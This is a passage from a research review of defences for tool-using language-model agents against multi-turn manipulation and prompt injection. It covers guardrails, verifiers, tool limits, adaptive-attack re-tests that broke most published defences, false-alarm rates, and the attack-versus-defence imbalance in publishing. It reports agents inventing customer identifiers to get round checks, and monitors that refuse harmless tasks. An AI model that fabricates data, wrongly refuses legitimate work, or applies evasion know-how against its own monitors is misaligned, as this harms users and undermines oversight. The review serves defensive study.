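Rules about data leaving the organisation also miss harm that stays inside it, such as the STAC attack that destroys the only copy of a document. *Sapien* (2026) offers a more general method, in which the developer describes the permitted sequences of calls. A new call runs only if all the calls so far, including the new one, match the start of a permitted sequence. A developer could, for instance, permit a deletion only after a successful backup, but someone has to think of that requirement before an attacker exploits its absence.

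### Guardrails that judge each step

A step-level guardrail uses a model to judge each pending tool call, so developers don't have to foresee every dangerous sequence. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, which reads the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, and the pending call. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe. In training, its reward starts at 1 and falls by one-third of a point for each wrong answer.

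The table compares TS-Guard with GPT-4o on recorded steps from three benchmarks. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe calls flagged as unsafe, calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Source of the steps | Unsafe calls caught, TS-Guard | False alarms, TS-Guard | Unsafe calls caught, GPT-4o | False alarms, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 97.0% | 46% | 96.2% | 78% |
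| ASB | 93.9% | 4% | 60.1% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 89.5% | 7% | 100.0% | 62% |

The high false-alarm rate on AgentHarm may be less serious than it looks, because some of those safe calls are probably harmless steps in harmful tasks. But even at a rate of 7%, a legitimate session with ten calls would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

The response to an alarm therefore matters a great deal. Mou and colleagues send TS-Guard's explanation back to the agent so that it can choose another action, whereas some other guardrails end the task. They report that this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10% when the agent was attacked with planted instructions.

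TS-Guard's design assumes one initial user request, so these results don't cover a user who reveals a harmful task bit by bit. The STAC test of ShadowMem is closer to that problem, because ShadowMem's judge also checks each call before it runs and has notes on the whole session.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guardrail that judges an agent's whole trajectory. It checks whether the agent did anything unsafe, then identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory reports that the guardrail was more accurate than existing guard models on three sets of recorded sessions. When the guardrail judges a finished session, it is too late to block any of the tool calls.

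### Enforcing company rules

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how enforcement affects customer-service agents. They ran 2,970 conversations with two small open models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under written company rules. In the basic version, every tool call ran immediately. The strictest version added a planning step and a verifier, a language model that was given the company's rules and could send a call back for revision. After three rejections in one turn, the call ran anyway.

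The study measures how well agents follow rules in ordinary work, since the customers were not attackers. "Safe success" in the table means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Model and setting | Overall success, basic | Overall success, with verifier | Safe success, basic | Safe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
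| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Enforcement barely changed overall success, and safe success stayed below 5%. Agents with the verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

The effect of longer conversations differed between the models. GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks by turn 5 without the verifier and 9.3% with it. By turn 10, the figures were 22.7% and 20.7%, and the gap later disappeared. GLM-4-9B needed more turns. It had completed 22.0% without the verifier and 20.7% with it by turn 15. By turn 30, the figures were 28.7% and 25.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

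Sah and colleagues give no similar breakdown for safe success. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, they varied the turn limit from 10 to 80, and safe success stayed near zero. Overall success in that test was 3.2% with 15 turns and 5.2% with 30, compared with about 21% for the same model in the main study. They attribute the difference to separate runs with a simulated customer whose behaviour varies, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the exact percentages.

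The verifier blocked 94.1% of the rule-breaking calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail, yet almost none of the successes were safe. Sah and colleagues explain that agents rarely found a permitted alternative after a block. This can't be the whole explanation, because three rejections in a row happened in only 28 conversations in the study. The verifier must also have approved many calls that the later audit counted as violations.

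Most of these retail violations involved made-up customer or order details. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer declined to identify himself, so the agent tried an invented name and postcode, and the shop's system accepted them. Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary software reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. Their proposal closely resembles the stricter payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

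The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the verifier tax and rates the certainty of the finding as very low. *LedgerAgent* (2026) suggests that enforcement need not make agents worse. Its agent keeps the facts of a case in a separate ledger, and software checks the ledger against the company's rules before anything changes. Across four customer-service domains, this agent completed more tasks on average than a standard one, with the largest gains when it had to succeed repeatedly at the same task. The ledger also keeps the facts available to the agent, so the improvement may not come from the checks.

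Giving the agent better help after a blocked call could also make limits on tools less disruptive. The system in *MENTOR* (2026) uses the session's history to calculate which values would have been allowed in the call. For example, if a customer may change a booking only to certain flights, the agent can then offer those flights instead of guessing again.

### Which harms can limits rule out?

A limit on tools can rule out a harm when the software can identify it from the tool call or from a record that the conversation can't change. A customer-service agent can't send a reset link to a stranger if the software accepts only the address already on the account. An agent without a deletion tool can't delete a file unless another tool, such as a terminal, lets it delete files. A fixed list of recipients stops the payroll leak if the contractor isn't on it and the user can't add names. These protections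 hold even if the attacker completely convinces the model, but a mistake in the software or the labels can still undo them.

Requiring a person to confirm irreversible steps gives the same protection only if that person isn't the suspected manipulator. The user is a good person to ask when a web page has misled the agent, but if the user may be the attacker, the request has to go to the account's owner or a manager. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that an approval name the exact payee and amount, so that permission for one payment can't authorise another.

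Limits on tools can't rule out harm that uses only the permissions a legitimate task needs. The tools that send a newsletter can also send fraudulent emails, and an administrator who may delete old files can choose the wrong ones on purpose. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't cover these attacks, or attacks that aim only to make the agent write something harmful. In these cases the defence still has to judge what the user is trying to do, although a cap on the number of emails or deletions would limit the damage.

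## Do the reported results hold up in realistic use?

Many of the reported results probably don't hold up. In 2025, researchers re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences let more than 90% of these attacks through, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. None of the 12 specifically targets multi-turn manipulation, but the multi-turn defences for agents have so far faced much milder tests. These defences also raise false alarms, and at the false-alarm rates reported for some monitors, honest users would trigger nearly all the alarms in ordinary traffic.

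### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out the re-tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argue that developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that has little computing time and isn't adapted to the defence. Neither test shows how well the defence works against someone who studies it and sets out to beat it. For the re-tests, they used a large computing budget, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and checked the successes by hand.

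The 12 defences use four approaches: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. All four did badly against the adapted attacks. On AgentDojo, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and a similar prompting defence, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

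Attacks on MELON, one of the hidden-check defences, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence's design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Keeping the design secret would therefore have prevented only a small share of the successful attacks.

These percentages show how far a result can depend on the attacker, but they can't be used to rank the defences because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the adapted attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breaker, the training method that Gong and colleagues combined with D-Judge.

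The results of the adapted attacks are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure how much effort that would take. Their attacks on filters also used the filters' confidence scores, which a public service would normally hide. They accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. But the worst case matters a good deal for an agent that can move money, because one skilled attacker may be enough.

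### People who keep trying

Human attackers did even better than the automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a success for the participants if any one of them succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute has published results from a much larger competition. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports that members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts led an agent to break its rules, for example by opening data without permission or carrying out a forbidden financial action.

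Only about 3.3% of attempts succeeded, yet nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Both results can be true because attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. This is only an illustration, since real attempts vary in quality and people learn from their failures. A company could suspend an account after repeated failed attacks, but its monitor would need to link attempts across separate conversations.

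Zou and colleagues found little relationship between how well an agent resisted manipulation and its size, its capability or the computing power it used while answering. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to manipulate.

Zou and colleagues also found that successful attacks often worked on other models and tasks. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that successful sequences worked on a different model in only 11.8% of trials. The difference may be due to how the attacks were selected, because Zou and colleagues built their benchmark from especially effective attacks, while Jain and colleagues replayed any sequence that had worked once. If the strongest attacks do transfer well, D-Judge is more vulnerable than the earlier figure suggests, because an attacker can refine the messages on another model before using them.

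The competition measured prompt injection in general, so its figures are not success rates for multi-turn manipulation. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an earlier test of chatbot defences in which single-prompt attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but human attackers who used several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time.

### Which multi-turn defences have faced an adaptive attacker?

None of the multi-turn defences for agents described above has published results against attackers as well equipped as those of Nasr and colleagues. The four professional testers who attacked ToolShield did not tailor their attacks to its notes. Li, Yu and colleagues also lengthened attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ten turns, and the notes cut their success rate from 58.6% to 11.5%. This shows that ToolShield can cope with longer attacks, but not necessarily with attacks designed to defeat it. The attackers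 in ShadowMem's tests could respond to the agent's behaviour but had no access to the monitor. DART has not been tested against adaptive attacks.

Two other teams have tried to evade their own defences. Li, He and colleagues told their attacker the wording of each defensive prompt, but the attacker used this information badly. The example from Kekatos and colleagues is more useful because they found a weakness in their first payee rule and repaired it. But they did not test the repaired rule against a user who manipulates the agent over several turns.

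An adaptive test can also give false reassurance if the attacker adapts badly. When Gong and colleagues warned the attacker's judge model that D-Judge might have rewritten the replies, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time, the same rate as without the warning. That test alone would have made D-Judge look robust, but letting the attacker continue after a top score nearly doubled the rate.

Some defences do poorly even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. Gong and colleagues tested two conversation monitors against five live attacks on GPT-4o. Average attack success fell from 58.3% to 54.2% with Temporal Context Awareness and to 50.2% with Neural Barrier Function, which tries to stop a conversation from becoming unsafe. It fell to 40.4% with Qwen3Guard, which judges each exchange separately, so a monitor that follows the whole conversation can do worse than a good single-exchange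 filter.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report similarly disappointing results for AgentSpec, the rule language for tool calls. AgentSpec's three creators are also among DART's developers. Their hand-written rules never fired on a sample of attacks from MT-AgentRisk, because each call was permissible by itself, and 80% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack, the rules stopped every attack but also blocked many harmless tasks, letting through only 40% with Llama 3.1 8B and 10% with Mistral Small 24B. The rules relied on a list of permitted recipients and other targets learned from one model's normal behaviour, and the list didn't fit the other models. Rules written for one set of tools also caught almost nothing when applied to another.

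DART's own results vary with the type of attack. On chat attacks from the ActorAttack team, a version of DART without denoising caught at least 92% of successful attacks on five models but only 14% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same version caught every attack on that model in MT-AgentRisk.

### How many alarms would be false?

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If *a* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

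ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

Suppose again that a service has 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of which are attacks, and that a monitor catches all 100 but has a false-alarm rate of 12%, DART's average on MT-AgentRisk. The monitor would raise 11,988 false alarms a day (12% of the 99,900 other conversations), and only 0.8% of its alarms would be real. If attacks were ten times as common, still only about 8% would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original attack rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

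A small test can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. A common rule of thumb is that if none of *n* harmless sessions raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to support that figure. DART's tests used 40 harmless sessions per model on each benchmark.

*NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system for agents that use tools, shows the same difficulty. The researchers wrote 120 sessions, of which 95 contained an unsafe step, such as sending out data gathered earlier or gradually gaining more access. The system caught none of the 95 without a memory of the session, but with memory it caught them all and raised no false alarms on the 25 legitimate sessions. The improvement in detection is too large to be due to chance, but the result on legitimate sessions is weak evidence that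 false alarms are rare. The study's confidence interval includes false-alarm rates of up to almost 14%, which would mean about 13,600 false alarms a day in the example above.

Long sessions make false alarms more likely. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the rate for the whole session at 1%, the chance per turn must be about 0.05%. Errors in one session are rarely independent, since the same unusual job may trigger several alarms, but RECAST's measured false-alarm rate also rose with length. A monitor that checks every tool call has even more chances to be wrong, because an agent may make several calls in one turn.

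The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged 12% of harmless sessions, and refusals of harmless tasks rose by eight percentage points. About two in three false alarms therefore seem to have ended in a refusal. In the example above, roughly 8,000 honest users a day would be refused.

Gentler reminders can do less damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added one to 32 harmless sessions in which a third party might plant instructions. The agent still made a tool call in all 32 and chose the same function in 94%. The reminder on MT-AgentRisk told the agent to refuse the whole task, which probably explains much of the difference. After a false warning about a web page, the agent can still carry on with the user's work, which it usually can't do if it wrongly suspects the user.

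### Delay and running cost

DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, or about 3 to 11 seconds over 20 steps. This delay would grow with longer contexts, and those in the test reached only a few thousand tokens. Simulating the agent's possible next actions takes about 6.7 seconds per step, which would add more than two minutes over 20 steps. That is more time per step than a small agent needs for its own work, which took Qwen3-8B 3.9 seconds.

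Extra checks also cost money. Li, Yu and colleagues compared ToolShield's notes with a second instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that checked the trajectory at every step. On 100 multi-turn tasks, attack success was 15% with the notes (running cost $0.66), 16% with the checker ($1.22) and 7% with both ($1.86). Adding the checker to the notes therefore roughly halved attack success but nearly tripled the cost. It could also cause more needless refusals, because either defence could wrongly stop a task.

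D-Judge adds a longer delay during an attack because it needs an average of 2.5 attempts to produce an acceptable rewrite, rather than 1.5. Rewriting a 300-token reply would then take about 4.1 seconds instead of 2.4.

### The main defences compared

The table covers the defences with the most informative tests. The figures in the last column use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

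| Defence | Tested with tools? | Access needed | Tests against adaptive attackers | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolShield | Yes | The agent's instructions, and a sandbox to prepare the notes | Human-written attacks, not tailored to the notes | Claude completed 94.1% of tasks, compared with 95.3% without it |
| ShadowMem | Yes | The session record, and control over tool calls | Attacker responds to the agent but has no access to the monitor | The agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks in the STAC test |
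| DART | Yes | The model's weights | None | Refusals rose from 7% to 15% on MT-AgentRisk and not at all on ASEval |
| ReDiR | Yes | The model's weights | Extra harmless requests from a fixed list | No refusals in 50 harmless tasks |
| Stricter payee rule | Yes, on recordings | Tool calls and their results | Several evasions, all stopped | The first version flagged 24.0% of harmless banking runs, and the stricter one added none |
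| TurnGate | No | Draft replies | Live attackers, in chat only | Fewer refusals than monitors that can't see the draft |
| SpecGuard | No | Messages and replies | None, only recorded conversations | Flagged 2.8% to 10.7% of harmless conversations |
| D-Judge | No | Replies before the user sees them | Several changes to the attacker's judge and stopping rule | GPT-4's score for general conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10 |

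A company that rents a closed model can't use DART or ReDiR, but it could use ToolShield, ShadowMem or payee rules, which work outside the model. Of these, only the payee rules have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, and they cover just one type of action.

### What is known about commercial products?

Google's Model Armor, which companies can already buy, was one of the filters that let through more than 90% of adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They name Meta's Llama team and xAI among those who have evaluated safeguards on fixed collections of known attacks. A low attack success rate in such an evaluation is little evidence of how well a safeguard would stop an attacker who tries something new.

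Outsiders usually can't tell which safeguards a commercial agent has. If it refuses a request, the reason may be the model's training, the developer's instructions or a separate monitor that reads the conversation. Li, Yu and colleagues found GPT-5.2 much harder to manipulate than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that OpenAI invested more in safety training, citing its system card, which reports the developer's safety tests of the model. That inference is reasonable, but their own test observed only the agents' behaviour, so it couldn't confirm the cause. Cisco's comparison of commercial models has a different limitation, because it tested the models without the instructions and filters of a finished product.

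A developer could settle much of this by disclosing how many turns and attempts the testers had, whether the agent had working tools, and whether the product's usual safeguards were switched on. It would also need to disclose the false-alarm rate on real users' sessions and whether the safeguards connect events in separate conversations. Incident reports could include similar details, such as the number of messages an attacker needed, which Meta did not give for the Instagram takeovers.

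### What would a fair common test contain?

Researchers currently test each defence on its own set of models, attacks and harmless tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes a common framework, in which a monitor watches the messages between an agent, its user and its tools, and can end the session. The framework includes a cost model and defines a step, usually as a text message from the agent together with the tool calls that follow and their results. A shared definition matters because DART's developers count each user message or tool result separately, while ToolShield's developers count exchanges between user and agent. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would therefore mean different things in the two studies. The framework does not cover attacks on the developer's instructions.

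A fair test would run every defence on the same agents and tasks, with working tools. Some attackers would be users and others third parties who plant instructions, since a defence such as ReDiR can do well against one and much less well against the other. The attackers would have a full description of the defence and a fixed budget. The results would give the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, because a single figure doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

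The organisers should choose the harmless sessions as carefully as the attacks. These sessions should come from real users, because a detector can do very well on machine-written chats and fail on real ones. They should also include long sessions and tasks that look risky, such as deleting old logs or sending a payroll file to an authorised accountant. With several thousand harmless sessions, the organisers could set every monitor to the same low false-alarm rate and compare how many attacks each one catches.

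Tests should measure success by what happened in the files, accounts and databases, not by whether the agent's last message was a refusal. They should also record whether an alarm came before or after the harmful action, because a monitor such as the one in *THRD* may react a turn too late.

Part of the test would have to stay secret and change over time. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They recommend that developers first try to break their own defences by hand, then release them in a form that other people can easily attack. Large-scale human testing is expensive, so the organisers could begin with known strong attacks, such as those collected by Zou and colleagues, and use human testers only on defences that survive them.

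## Why does attack research outnumber defence research?

A convincing defence study takes more work than a convincing attack study, which is probably the main reason attack research on agents outnumbers defence research. Publication incentives may also contribute, but the evidence for them is mixed. The gap may be smaller than it appears in the published record, because companies keep some of their defences private. No study has measured how much each cause contributes.

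### One failure or every attack

Zhang, who counted attack and defence papers across AI security, argues that the two kinds of paper make different kinds of claim. An attack paper claims that a failure exists, so one working example can be enough. Readers expect a defence to hold against a whole range of attacks, on many models, without making the system slow or useless. For a defence D and a set of attacks A, the claims are

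attack: there is an *a* in A that defeats D

defence: no *a* in A defeats D

One counterexample refutes the second claim, while no number of failed attempts refutes the first.

Zhang's example is federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their data. Some attacks reconstruct the private data from the updates that the parties send. These attacks work best when each update comes from a single training example, but researchers have to show that a defence works in broader and more realistic conditions. The defence may also have to avoid weakening other protections, since a method that makes a model more robust can reduce its privacy.

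Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models have made this problem worse. Earlier research on image classifiers often limited the attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, so a defence could aim for an exactly defined property:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, f(x) is the label the classifier gives it, δ is the attacker's change, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, such as 8/255 of the full range. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that the property holds. Rando and colleagues see no equally meaningful limit for text, because a harmful reply is harmful however the user words the request. Developers therefore train models on known attacks or add filters, but neither method provides a guarantee.

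Zhang's data give this explanation some support. A review of certified robustness, which deals with proofs of the kind just described, cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. A review of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person, cites 31 defence papers and no attack papers. Defence research seems to do well where researchers can say exactly what they want to guarantee. However, both reviews are about a type of defence, so they would cite many defence papers anyway.

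### Do reviewers favour attacks?

Zhang suggests that attack papers are easier to publish because a surprising weakness looks like a clearer contribution than a gradual improvement in protection. Every new model also gives attackers a new target. A post on *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of the computer architecture society SIGARCH, describes a type of reviewer who sees no point in publishing a defence with any weakness. The post shows that researchers recognise this attitude, but not how common it is.

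Some weak defences still get published. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes one that a leading security conference accepted although its evaluation code contained a bug. When he changed one line, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Nasr and colleagues' re-tests of 12 published defences suggest this case was not isolated. It seems that defences can often pass peer review with weak tests and undergo strict ones only later.

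Reviewers can object to attack papers too. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a reviewer for the same conference criticises submissions that describe a target, an attack and a result without explaining why the finding matters or whether it applies elsewhere.

The prospect of later failure may still discourage people from working on defences. Zhang argues that researchers tend to see a defence as a temporary repair, whereas an attack can keep its prestige after developers fix the weakness. This could affect which projects people choose even if reviewers treat both kinds of paper equally. One attack paper can break many defences, as the re-tests did, so a broken defence doesn't always add an attack paper to the count.

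Personal taste may matter too. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini writes that he studies attacks because he enjoys solving puzzles. He is only one researcher, but if many others feel the same way, better rewards for defence work would persuade fewer researchers to switch to it than Zhang hopes.

### What the venue figures show

Zhang's breakdown by venue is the best quantitative evidence on publication incentives. Among the papers cited in the 16 reviews, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.1. AI venues published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. The ratios for individual conferences vary much more.

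| Field | Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| Security | IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| Security | NDSS | 2.33 |
| Security | ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| General AI | ICLR | 0.95 |
| General AI | ICML | 0.84 |
| General AI | NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| General AI | AAAI | 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR | 4.64 |
| Computer vision | ICCV | 10.00 |
| Computer vision | ECCV | 17.00 |

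Zhang concludes that the norms of each research community help shape the balance between attack and defence research. The figures are evidence that the difficulty of defence alone doesn't explain the gap, since a given defence is equally hard to build whichever conference it is submitted to. But the conferences may attract different kinds of defence. A new training method tested on standard data suits NeurIPS and may take less work than a protected system that runs in practice.

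The figures cover published papers, not submissions, so they can't show that reviewers prefer attacks. Suppose one conference receives 100 attack papers and 50 defence papers and accepts 20% of each, publishing 20 attacks and 10 defences. Another receives 75 of each and accepts 27% of the attack papers and 13% of the defence papers. It also publishes about 20 attacks and 10 defences, despite accepting attack papers at a higher rate. Even that higher rate might reflect better attack papers rather than a preference among reviewers.

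The choice of reviews also affects the comparison. Defence papers on certified robustness often appear at general AI conferences. If, say, 130 of the 162 papers in the certified robustness review came from AI venues, leaving them out would raise the ratio of attack to defence papers at AI venues from 1.12 to about 2, close to the ratio at security venues. The very high ratios at ICCV and ECCV are probably based on only one or two defence papers each. Zhang attributes the pattern in computer vision to a long tradition of using attacks to expose fragile image classifiers.

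### Access to working agents

Hossain and colleagues propose a more practical reason for the imbalance in research on agents. Researchers can test many attacks with only API access to a model, but testing a defence requires an agent with tools and an environment to use them in.

The topics of the 85 papers in their review fit this explanation. Prompt injection appears in 36 papers, deliberately altered inputs in 30 and jailbreaking in 16. Only three papers cover planting malicious code for an agent to run, and two cover an agent's code escaping from its sandbox. Hossain and colleagues point out that researchers can test the common topics with single messages through an ordinary interface, but need a complete agent to test the rare ones. Convenience seems to influence what people study. But these counts include attack papers, so the inconvenience of working with tools holds back both attack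 and defence research.

Hossain and colleagues also blame a lack of shared benchmarks. They count eight datasets for testing agent security but find no agreed procedure for using them, which makes defences hard to compare. A conference chair interviewed for *The Experts' Insights on the Peer Review Process of Evaluating Security Papers* says that computer security as a whole also has no established metrics. Attack researchers lack a common procedure too, but this probably hurts them less, because an attack can be interesting without outperforming other attacks.

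### What a multi-turn defence study needs

Multi-turn manipulation makes a good defence study harder to run. Researchers need whole sessions instead of single prompts, and tools that respond to the agent's actions. They also need harmless conversations that resemble the attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence.

A defence study can require only moderately more sessions than an attack study. Suppose researchers test five agents on 100 harmful tasks, and the attacker gets ten attempts at each. An attack study needs up to 5,000 sessions. A defence study needs those sessions both with and without the defence, plus 100 sessions on harmless tasks per agent in each condition. That makes up to 11,000 sessions, just over twice as many. Showing that false alarms are rare takes more harmless sessions. With 3,000 per defended agent instead of 100, the maximum rises to 25,500.

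Preparing the sessions is probably harder than running them. To make a harmless counterpart to the payroll leak, someone has to write the files, the permissions and the conversation so that only the authorisation differs. An adaptive attacker is also hard to reuse, because someone has to study each new defence and adapt the attack to it, whereas an attack researcher can run one method against every available model.

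Recent defence studies, including those of DART and ReDiR, did little testing on harmless sessions or against adaptive attackers. The cost of these tests could explain this, but so could reviewers not asking for more of them.

Testing a defence for agents seems to be a bigger obstacle than building one. Zhang's clearest example of a defence that is hard to build comes from hardware. An attacker with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the device that runs it, while the defender may have to redesign the device. Defences for agents can be much easier to build, as ToolShield's notes show.

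Tools and long conversations also make attackers' work harder. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs when an agent calls tools repeatedly, which makes attacks hard to refine. They also say that the high cost of adding tasks limits the more rigorous test environments, which both sides use. So the demands of multi-turn research alone don't imply that attack research outnumbers defence research by more than it does in other areas.

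### Defences that companies keep private

Companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to explain how. Zhang cites a review of attacks that copy models from users' devices, whose authors knew of no industry defences against several of the threats and couldn't tell whether such defences were missing or secret. If many are secret, the gap between attack and defence research is smaller than publications suggest, but we can't tell how much smaller by counting papers.

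Some companies do publish their defences. Meta has released Llama Prompt Guard 2, and Zscaler's researchers have published their conversation monitor. But secrecy also makes public defence research harder. Rando and colleagues note that developers update closed models without announcing it and surround them with other safeguards. As a result, academics can't repeat an old experiment on the same system or tell whether a new defence would improve on what a company already has.

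### Are many attack papers unnecessary?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the AI security researcher Javier Rando argues that much of the attack literature adds little. He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly higher scores. He distinguishes papers that find a new kind of weakness from papers that exploit a familiar one more effectively. His typical example of the second kind is a paper showing that a modified attack raises the success rate by 5% on models that everyone already knew were vulnerable. As evidence that such gains matter little, he points out that researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than with its slightly improved successors.

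Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The influential work that followed the classic paper either found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or developed protections, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory, and security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on small variations.

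Rando thinks that, to be worthwhile, a jailbreak paper should break a defence that its developers claim is robust, or study a new kind of system, such as powerful agents. By this standard, the first demonstrations that agents misuse tools over several turns were worth publishing, but a paper on another fictional pretext for jailbreaking a chatbot would not be. He also wants a high standard for defence papers, so he is not arguing for publishing more of them.

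He reports three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the responsibility. Rando agrees, but thinks that articles like his encourage people to reflect and that colleagues can help them choose better projects.
- Incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees with this too, but would rather see the same people work on more promising problems.
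- The field may be making progress, because real systems have become harder to break. Rando accepts that they have, but attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many components. He says that attackers have still broken every system in some way, and that closed systems make it harder to measure scientific progress.

Rando's answer underrates the second reply, because a beginner may need a modest project before attempting a difficult one. He also doesn't count how many jailbreak papers are redundant, but if a high proportion are, the attack-to-defence ratio exaggerates how far knowledge of attacks is ahead of knowledge of defences. The MT-JailBench results support him indirectly, because a different budget or judge can reverse the ranking, so a reported gain of a few points means little.

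### The case against changing the balance

Zhang takes seriously the view that attack research should come first. Nobody can design a good defence against an undiscovered failure, and a premature defence may protect the wrong part of a system. Attack papers reveal assumptions developers didn't know they were making. They can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as later work did for some attacks on federated learning.

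Zhang replies that researchers have spent years mapping several older areas, and that the gap widened as AI security matured. This reply is weaker for agents, because most of the research is very recent and developers keep adding tools and forms of memory that create new weaknesses. But several independent tests have now shown that agents do more harm over several turns, and another test of the same kind would probably teach us less than a careful attempt to stop those attacks.

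A second objection is that weak defences mislead people. A company that trusts one may give its agent access to payments it would otherwise have withheld, and end up worse off than with no defence. Carlini says in an older post, *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, that researchers now at least try to attack their own defences, but in almost all cases still don't do it correctly. He would prefer small improvements with sound tests to sweeping claims that turn out to be false. The objection is a strong argument against counting defence papers as progress, but not against funding better ones.

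The SIGARCH post argues that imperfect defences are worthwhile because sophisticated attacks take a lot of engineering, so many attackers keep using simple ones that such defences can stop. The post makes an exception for advanced attacks that someone can automate and apply to a large class of systems. Attacks on language-model agents may well fall under that exception, since STING already automates multi-turn attacks, and Zou and colleagues found that successful attacks often worked on other models.

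Another possibility is that enough defences exist but too few organisations use them. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, because a defence can add delay, reduce performance or require changes to existing systems. In the Instagram takeovers, for example, the missing safeguard was a check that the email address matched the account, which required no new research. But Zhang argues that public research is still necessary because private engineering doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works. Deployment is also not the only problem for a general-purpose agent whose own user is the attacker, because no available defence has passed a demanding test.

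### Proposed remedies

Zhang calls for stronger rewards for defence research but does not propose a specific scheme. Zhang mentions more realistic evaluations, work on deployment, well-maintained benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang does not ask for fewer attack papers, whereas Rando thinks researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

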